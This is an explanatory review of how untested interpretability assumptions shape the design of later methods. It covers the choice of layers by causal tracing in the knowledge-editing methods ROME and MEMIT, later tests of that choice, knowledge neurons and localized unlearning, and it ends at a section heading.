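# How Untested Interpretability Assumptions Enter the Design of Later Methods

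## What it means to build a method on an interpretation of a model

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network and why the network produces the outputs it does. The field exists because nobody writes a modern network's behaviour by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Engineers choose a structure, training data and a rule for adjusting the network's numbers, and the behaviour results from those adjustments.

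Researchers study what a network has learned by using interpretive heuristics, procedures that turn its internals into an account a person can read, such as a map of the image regions that mattered or a list of the layers that hold a fact. Other researchers then build methods on that account. If a fact sits in certain layers, for example, a tool for correcting facts should presumably change those layers. People can adopt and copy such a tool before anyone has checked whether the account is true, or whether it was the right guide for building the tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, describes the confusion of hypotheses with conclusions as "commonplace".

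### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most networks discussed below are transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (image models use patches of the picture). It uses a lookup table to turn each token into a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. In the language model Alpaca-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

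No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes a correction and adds it, so every token has a running total that goes from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this total the residual stream, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out for language models. Write $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and leave aside a rescaling step. One layer then does the following:

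$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Alpaca-7B. For each token, a head gives the tokens it can draw on attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "Needle".

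The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part handles each token separately. The standard version computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the token's vector $h$ to a longer one, a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. Here, "neuron" means an entry of the longer vector. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word the same way, but notes that it can also mean a single dimension of any activation (the numbers a network computes for a given input).

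After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

The final vector is a sum of the outputs of heads and layers, but these outputs are not independent contributions to the answer. Each depends on the earlier ones, because every layer takes the running total as its input. Removing a head therefore changes what the later layers receive, and they may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues count it among the reasons why correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

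Training sets the numbers in these matrices, which are the network's weights. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the weights over a very large body of text so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Models learn many facts at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions or stop giving certain answers. It can change every weight or only some. LoRA, a common version that uses fewer resources, keeps the original matrices fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest form, a matrix $W$ becomes $W + ba^\top$, and training changes only the vectors $a$ and $b$.

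A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations exist only while it processes a particular input. Some of the methods below change weights, and others change activations as the model runs. Both require someone to decide where in the model to make the change.

### Three claims in one method

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe how researchers usually decide where in a model a behaviour is localized. They use a heuristic to choose a place that might be responsible for the behaviour. Then they run inputs through the model, record the activations at that place and edit them. If the behaviour changes as they expected, they count this as evidence that the heuristic found the right place.

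This sequence contains three distinct statements. The *interpretive claim* is that the heuristic's account of the model is true, meaning that the behaviour depends on this place. The *design assumption* is that a method will therefore work better if it acts on this place rather than another. The *performance claim* is that the finished method does its task well, for whatever reason.

Suppose a pumping station has lost pressure. A gauge on the control panel indicates that one valve is worn, and a technician replaces it.

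The gauge may be right that the valve is worn, but replacing the valve won't help if the pressure loss comes from a blocked pipe. Even if the pressure does return, the new valve may not be the reason. The technician has to shut the station down and flush the pipes to replace any part, and the flushing may have cleared the blockage. Replacing a bolt would then have worked just as well, so it would be wrong to conclude that the worn valve caused the pressure loss, even though the reading was correct and the repair worked.

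A good rule can also rest on a false reading. Suppose a wiring fault makes the gauge respond to low flow instead of wear. The valve is sound, but replacing the part the gauge points to still helps because the replacement valves have a wider bore, which a station with low flow needs. Even a technician who has a true reading and makes the best available choice of part can fall short of the required pressure if a pump elsewhere is also failing.

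In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied methods that rewrite a fact in the layers of a language model where a heuristic had located it. They regard the heuristic as a reasonable way to locate facts, but found that its results gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit. The editing methods still work well.

When a method works, the explanation offered for it becomes more persuasive than it should be. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of batch normalisation, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training. Its inventors explained its benefits by a loosely defined quantity, "internal covariate shift". Later authors repeated this explanation as well known, although some work suggested that it was inaccurate, and the technique kept working regardless.

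### What would test each claim

The cleanest way to test an interpretive claim is on a model whose workings researchers already know. Sharkey and colleagues mention a tool for attributing behaviour to components that its makers checked on a simple model with a known algorithm. Researchers don't have this knowledge of large models, so they also test on a network that they know has nothing in it to find. They keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones and run the same analysis.

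*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. When BERT had random weights and was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could still tell from its activations, with better than trivial accuracy, whether a review was positive. The paper also cites reports that most of the main families of heuristics have produced plausible accounts of random networks. If a heuristic gives as good an account of a random network as of a trained one, its account is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

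Passing this test proves much less than failing it. *Dead Salmons* itself calls it a low bar, since several incompatible accounts of a trained network can all pass. The evidence must also be of the right kind. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a classifier can read a concept from activations, this shows only that the concept is decodable there. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention.

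A design assumption implies that a heuristic's choice works better than the alternatives, so testing it means running the same method with that choice and with others of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related control, switching off an equal number of random components, as recommended and common. The results vary a good deal. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a classifier for sprays of particles from colliders and compares six selected attention heads, out of 16, with 200 random sets of six. Only eight of the random sets did as well or better. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), the task was to stop vision-language models from naming a misleading word in a picture instead of the object. On the easy and medium test sets, switching off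 the selected heads and switching off random heads from the same layers gave results within five correct answers of each other, out of 3,166. The gap was larger only on the hard set, where switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers. The comparison used only one random draw of heads per test set.

A comparison can also clearly favour the heuristic. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted three quarters of the attention heads in a small language model to linear attention, which needs less computation because it compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. To decide which quarter to leave unconverted, they measured how much performance on a retrieval task fell when they replaced each head's output with its output on an altered input. The resulting model scored 98.70 on finding a single item in a text of a length the original model could handle, while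 a version that kept a fixed quarter of the heads in every layer scored 85.63. On longer texts the scores were 81.73 and 62.62. Choosing heads at random within each layer did about as well as the fixed quarter, and choosing them at random across the whole network did worse. The design assumption therefore held, though the test favoured it because the researchers had ranked the heads on shorter versions of the same retrieval tasks. On general reasoning the gap was about three points or less.

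A well-run comparison can still mislead if the method happens to suit the heuristic's choice. Wang and Veitch repeated an experiment that used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) to pick 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, then edited those heads to make the model answer more truthfully. With the original edit, the chosen heads clearly beat random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did just as well. The original edit and the choice of heads both came from statistics of the same activations, which probably explains much of the chosen heads' initial advantage.

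A benchmark tests a performance claim, but the score needs a comparison. The least demanding comparison is a trivial baseline, which is the same method with the heuristic's choice replaced by a random, uniform or fixed one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows why this baseline matters. Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in every image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and trained a classifier from scratch on what was left. It reached 63.53% accuracy, against 76.68% on intact images. If a compression method kept the 10% of pixels a heuristic ranks highest and reported 63% accuracy, it would be doing no better than random selection. Hooker and colleagues used random rankings to check heuristics for pixel importance, and many popular heuristics did no better than the random rankings.

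A method that ties with the trivial baseline may still perform well enough to be useful, but the tie removes the reason to credit the heuristic. A method that does poorly may also do better in another form, since a baseline comparison tests only one version of it. For example, a benchmark for steering language models ranked sparse autoencoders below simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, then changed how the autoencoders' features were selected and labelled, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA reference.

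### The choice of cases

The six cases that follow meet two conditions. A named method used a heuristic to make a specific choice, and a later experiment tested that choice. The heuristics are these:

- causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input, restores chosen activations and measures how much of the right answer returns;
- localisation for unlearning, which looks for the weights that hold knowledge a developer wants to remove;
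- attention weights, as a measure of which tokens matter;
- saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output;
- linear probes, as guides to where a model represents a concept;
- the superposition hypothesis, on which a network overlaps more features than it has neurons, and which motivates sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

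These conditions make it possible to say what happened in each case, but they also skew the sample. They exclude any method that nobody re-examined. They also exclude HydraHead, because its designers ran the comparison themselves, and such careful work is the most likely to have a sound design assumption. Surprising failures probably also attract more follow-up than confirmations.

Six cases of this kind therefore cannot show how common the problem is. Two recent audits measure how researchers word and document their findings. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at 10 papers and then at 30, and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. Neither audit measures how often a method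 rests on a false design assumption. That would require drawing methods at random from the literature and rerunning each one with the heuristic's choice removed.

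## Causal tracing and the choice of layers in knowledge editing

Some of the facts a language model learns are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct them is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing methods, which change a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. Most of these methods first look for where the model stores the fact and then change the weights there, an approach called locate-then-edit. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), causal tracing is a widely adopted way to find that location.

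### How causal tracing works

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "The Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model should supply the object. A trace compares three runs of the model:

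1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt concerns, and the right answer usually becomes far less likely.
3. In the restored run, they use the noised prompt again but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

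If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored activation must have carried information that the noise had destroyed. For subject $s$, relation $r$, object $o$ and the clean activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the tracing effect is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(t,\ell) = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

In an example from Hase and colleagues about the Space Needle, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 with the clean prompt and 0.001 with noise on the subject. If restoring some activation raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the drop. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer tends to have little effect, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored ten for the Space Needle and five in their main experiments, so even a sharp peak in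 a trace points to a group of layers.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL and averaged the results. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

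They then restored early activations while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, though restoring higher ones still did. This suggested that the lowest layers' effect depends on the MLP layers in between. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle MLP layers take in a subject's name and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

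Causal tracing concerns activations, but an editing method changes weights. A researcher who uses a trace to choose which layer to edit must assume that the layer whose output carries the fact is also the layer whose weights should change.

### From an averaged trace to an edited layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editing method in the same paper, relies on that assumption. It changes only the second MLP matrix in one layer ($W_2$ above, written $W$ here). Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of neuron activations that goes into the matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out.

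To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a new pair. It obtains the key $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, reading the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and averaging them. It finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent, looking for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely without changing much how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Then it writes the pair into the matrix:

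$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

When $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k_*$, the denominator cancels, $W k_*$ drops out and the result is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Using it minimises the total change to the layer's outputs for those keys. The change to $W$ has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update, a product of two vectors, but here both vectors come from a formula once $k_*$ and $v_*$ are known.

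ROME's formula works for any layer, so the user has to choose one. The default for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, is layer 6, based on the averaged traces. Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set they built of 21,919 records that each propose a false new answer, such as the wrong city for a landmark. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% on rephrased prompts. It still gave the right answer the higher probability for 78.9% of prompts about similar subjects. A fine-tuning method that limits the size of the weight change scored only 47.9% on rephrased prompts.

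ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They ran causal tracing on GPT-J with and without the contribution of the MLP layers and saw a large difference that shrank after layer 8. They chose to edit layers 3 through 8 rather than a single layer.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the last subject token after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After every step, MEMIT recomputes the activations, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. Within a layer, it writes all the facts at once with

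$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the difference between the desired values and the current outputs, and $C_0$ protects existing associations. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row achieved 21.0%, less than the 69.6% of ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes.

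Both methods therefore had good scores and an explanation for them: they edited the layers where the model kept its facts.

### Testing the choice of layer fact by fact

If that explanation is right, it should also apply to individual facts. An edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact that tracing places near layer 6 than for one it places near layer 18. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

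They traced every fact and then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers, from the first to the last. They measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

A score of 0 means the edit did not make the new answer more likely, and a score of 1 means the edit raised its probability to 1.

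The traces alone fit the explanation poorly. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. (Hase and colleagues number the layers from one, so MEMIT's range appears in their paper as 4 to 9.) ROME still rewrote these facts at layer 6.

At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

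Hase and colleagues then measured the share of the variance in rewrite scores ($R^2$) that a regression could explain from the edit layer, the tracing effect, or both. The edit layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, the tracing effect alone 0.016, and the two together 0.948. Once the edit layer is known, the tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of how well an edit will work.

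ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, so even a good predictor of editing success would have had little variation to explain. Failures at layer 28 probably account for most of the 0.947.

Tracing effects also add little to predictions of edit success for weaker editing methods. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of edit layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.756, leaving about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.758. Tracing helped slightly more in predicting whether a ROME edit carried over to rephrased prompts, raising $R^2$ from 0.279 to 0.303.

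Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different heuristic that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also separately analyzed 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. These should have been the easiest cases if tracing could guide editing at all, but tracing added only 0.002 to the $R^2$.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

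Replacing a fact is a different task from recovering one, which might explain the result. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing problems, some closer to what tracing measures, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last column below gives the most that the tracing effect added to the $R^2$ for any of these methods.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in $R^2$ |
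|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Produce a new, false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the right answer although the subject is noisy | 0.032 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most with removing it. Unlearning methods rely on a similar idea.

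Fact forcing was the exception. It uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has the same goal, to recover the right answer. When five layers were fine-tuned, tracing raised the $R^2$ from 0.634 to 0.666, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy input, because the other variants had changed the target and the direction of the edit without producing a similar gain. The exception has little practical use, because nobody needs to make a model recognise a subject hidden by noise. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

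### Why the original check missed this

Meng and colleagues checked their choice of layer by running ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL and averaging the results over facts. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. The averaged causal traces were also strongest at that token and in those layers. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

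Causal traces averaged over many facts can peak at the layer where editing works best, even when the traces of individual facts do not. For example, half of a model's facts might have broad traces centred on layer 4 and the other half broad traces centred on layer 8, while every edit works best at layer 6. The averaged trace can then peak at layer 6, although no single fact's trace does. Determining whether a fact's trace is informative about editing that fact therefore requires comparing traces with editing results fact by fact.

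An averaged trace could still be a sensible way to choose one layer for all facts, but its high rewrite score in GPT-J is weak evidence for this. The layer it led to had an average rewrite score of 99%, and one picked at random from the tested layers would probably have scored above 96%.

### What tracing may still get right

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing gives information about where a model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but not about the best place to change that fact.

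Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This is plausible because an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, finding the layers that store a fact would give little information about which other layers could store it.

They admit that this would be odd, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. The evidence on how interchangeable layers are is also open to interpretation. Both papers cite Zhao and colleagues (2021), who changed the order of a transformer's layers. Meng and colleagues cite the work as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

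Tracing also helped with decisions other than the choice of layer. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Traces can show large effects for both attention and MLP layers, so researchers needed editing experiments to establish that MLP weights are the better target. Hase and colleagues note that the evidence about tokens is also an average over facts, so it has the same weakness as the evidence about layers.

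Their result also limits what an edit can prove about where a fact is stored, because if edits succeed at almost any layer, success at the chosen layer is very weak evidence that the fact was there. Wang and Veitch later made a similar argument about attention heads.

### Later tests of the layer choice

Hase and colleagues worked with two models from before 2022, neither larger than 6 billion parameters. Several papers from 2026 look at newer ones.

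Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared ways of choosing which layer to edit with a refined version of ROME. They edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact, and also looked for a single "golden" layer that did best over a whole dataset. Across five datasets and three models, the golden layer usually came close to the best layer for each fact, with rewrite accuracy mostly above 0.95.

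The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical statements:

| Layer choice on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| One golden layer for all facts | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

In this direct test of the design assumption, the golden layer, a fixed layer found by trial and error, did 14 to 17 percentage points better than the layer chosen by tracing. The comparison somewhat favors the golden layer, because Datta and colleagues picked it using the test results. When they chose it on a separate dataset, it generally remained among the better layers. Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a heuristic that estimates the golden layer from gradients. They report that this heuristic consistently leads to better edits than tracing does.

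*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the question to models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In both models it studies, two other localisation heuristics agreed closely with causal tracing. This agreement between different methods gives some support to the interpretive claim. The design assumption did well only in LLaDA, where the layers with strong tracing effects were also the ones where edits worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked well in layers beyond those that tracing had highlighted. The paper therefore selects its editing layers by measuring edit success directly. The 0.98 correlation is across layers, not facts, so it does not show that a trace can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

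*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) raises doubts about causal tracing by showing that the layer it identifies for a fact can change with the prompt's wording. When the prompt said that the Eiffel Tower "is in the middle of" Paris, tracing placed the fact at layer 16. With "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", it was layer 12, and with "remains the most iconic structure in", layer 20. Rewording the prompt also changed the layer for the Space Needle's location from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, and a model may really use different layers for different sentences, but a method that edits a single layer needs one answer per fact.

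Recent editing methods still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. In one of its models, Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits rules rather than single facts, traces a rule's formula, description and worked instances separately. It finds that instances peak in later layers than the other two, and uses these profiles to choose which layers to edit. These finer traces might be better guides, but the profiles are again averages over many prompts, the form of evidence that made the original check misleading.

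### What else the successors inherited

Copying a method's settings is easier than repeating its causal trace. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT on GPT-J with the original layers, 3 to 8, and the original learning rate of 0.5. Using published settings is normal and often the fairest way to compare against a method, but it can also spread a poor setting through a whole family of methods.

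*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that later methods had adopted the learning rate used in ROME and MEMIT. These two methods use gradient descent to find the vector that will produce the new answer. Their learning rate of 0.5 makes each step large, so the search finishes quickly. They also shrink the vector whenever its length passes a limit. Later methods, among them PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit, adopted both the learning rate and the limit.

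Ye and colleagues found that the vectors the search finds were far too long compared with those the model normally computes at the same place, even after shrinking. The problem is easy to miss because the vectors still produce the new answer. With a lower learning rate, they fell within the normal range.

The difference matters because edited models tend to repeat the new answer where it doesn't belong. In one example, an edit changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and the model is then tested on his profession. After MEMIT edits, models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one for 73% of such questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 70% in Mistral-7B and 75% in Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. After ROME edits, the figures were lower but still 51% to 67%. The test compares only two answers, so a model that fails it would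 not necessarily say "Philadelphia" in conversation.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the design. MEMIT is supposed to teach the model a new answer to one question about Spike Hughes, but the edit also fits a cruder rule, to produce "Philadelphia" whenever his name appears. The way these methods build their keys makes the cruder rule likely. In the models they edit, a token's representation depends only on the text up to that token. The key computed at the last token of "Spike Hughes" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to discuss his birthplace or his profession, and so is the edited layer's output. Tracing gave the strongest support for editing at the last subject token, which works well for inserting a fact but also makes it hard to keep that fact from affecting answers to other questions.

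MEMIT-LTI, an earlier attempt by other researchers to fix the problem, adds three groups of constraints to MEMIT, each designed around a stage in how models recall facts. Ye and colleagues compared it with a much simpler baseline, ordinary MEMIT with a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline did better on every measure they used.

The fault that MEMIT-LTI was designed to correct came at least partly from an ordinary setting, the learning rate, but its designers explained and treated it using a theory of how the model recalls facts. The constraints they added may still help, since MEMIT-LTI kept the old learning rate and the comparison didn't test the constraints with the lower one.

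Edited models were also more capable than earlier tests had suggested. In those tests, a model usually had to complete an unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues asked it questions as a user would in a chat, for example which famous food comes from the city where Spike Hughes was born. After the edit, the answer should be cheesesteaks. Another language model graded how correctly the answers used the new fact, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits, 60.8 after MEMIT edits and 6.4 with no edit. Most ROME answers were entirely right or entirely wrong, with 56.7% receiving the top mark and 24.2% the lowest.

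The performance claim for ROME and MEMIT holds up fairly well in a setting their designers never tested. But these experiments did not compare different layers, so good scores are not evidence that tracing chose the right layers.

### An interpretability method built on an editing method

Editing methods are also used to interpret models. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use MEMIT to find the parts of a model involved in a particular fact. They edit the fact, for instance so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and compare the model's internal features before and after. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. Features that appear or disappear after the edit are candidates for carrying the old or the new fact.

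Friedman and Song cite Hase and colleagues' finding among the limitations of their method. They still follow the convention of using a causal trace to choose which layers to edit, and select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. As a precaution that many users of tracing skip, they also run MEMIT on eight ranges of layers with the same 1,000 facts and compare the results.

Many of the features they found are easy to connect to the edit. When an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, features for Roman antiquity and the papacy appeared, while features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared. Other features seem to come from the editing method. One feature in layer 7 appeared in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated, and its activations had no readable meaning. It appears at the subject's name, within the range of layers that MEMIT changes. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the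 act of editing rather than the edited fact, and advise readers to discount it. The choice of edit layers can therefore affect what a later heuristic finds.

They also tested whether the selected features had the expected effect on the unedited model. For comparison, they used an equal number of features chosen by a simpler rule, which ranks every feature by its influence on the answer. Switching on the top 5% of features for the new answer raised that answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 under the simpler rule. When they suppressed features for the old answer, the two sets did about equally well, and after a stricter filter the simpler rule's set did better.

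Friedman and Song warn that a localisation "can be wrong and still look convincing". People may believe that a ranked list of features with readable descriptions shows the mechanism behind a fact, when the method has measured only a change in an approximation of the model. They advise against using such lists, without independent verification, to make claims about what a deployed model knows.

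## Located weights as targets for unlearning and fine-tuning

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model rather than change it, for example a private phone number, a copyrighted text or instructions for a cyberattack. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Many unlearning methods borrow the locate-then-edit approach from knowledge editing. Hase and colleagues' erasure test already gave evidence against using causal tracing for this, but unlearning methods also use other heuristics.

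### Knowledge neurons

One of these heuristics is older than causal tracing. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the neurons that express a given fact. BERT fills in missing words, so their prompts had the form "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each neuron an attribution score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

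Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the researchers set the activation to $w$. The score adds up the changes in that probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value.

Some neurons respond to a prompt's wording rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept those that scored high on most of them. On average, 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 neurons remained per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between 2 and 5.

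Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Neurons selected only for being highly active had almost no effect. However, the integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching off a single neuron, so Dai and colleagues had selected neurons largely for the effect they went on to test. Their better evidence comes from web text, where the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on those that contained only the subject.

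To update facts and erase whole relations, they then changed the MLP weights attached to the neurons, and reported that this moderately influenced other knowledge. Some influence was likely, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues argued that the underlying thesis, that MLP weights store knowledge, is an oversimplification at best. They found that the same editing methods can also change how a model handles grammar, so a successful edit is not evidence that the weights store facts in particular.

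### Selecting weights and freezing the rest

A localised unlearning method starts with a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of knowledge to keep. It scores parts of the model by how much they matter for the forget set, selects the highest-scoring ones, and trains only those. *SIMU* (2025) lists several scoring methods, including causal tracing for layers and sums of gradients for neurons.

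With a simple training objective called gradient difference, each step changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}\big)$$

Each loss $L$ is high when the model assigns low probability to the answers in that set, so the step makes the forget set's answers less likely and the retain set's more likely. The step size is $\eta$. The mask $m$ is 1 for selected weights and 0 for all others, so only the selected weights change. Other objectives replace the expression in brackets and keep the mask.

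The mask is meant to protect unrelated knowledge, which training without a mask tends to damage. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) reported strong results from combining an improved way of choosing weights with existing unlearning algorithms. Such results suggest that the method performs well, but testing the design assumption requires comparing the chosen weights with others.

### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

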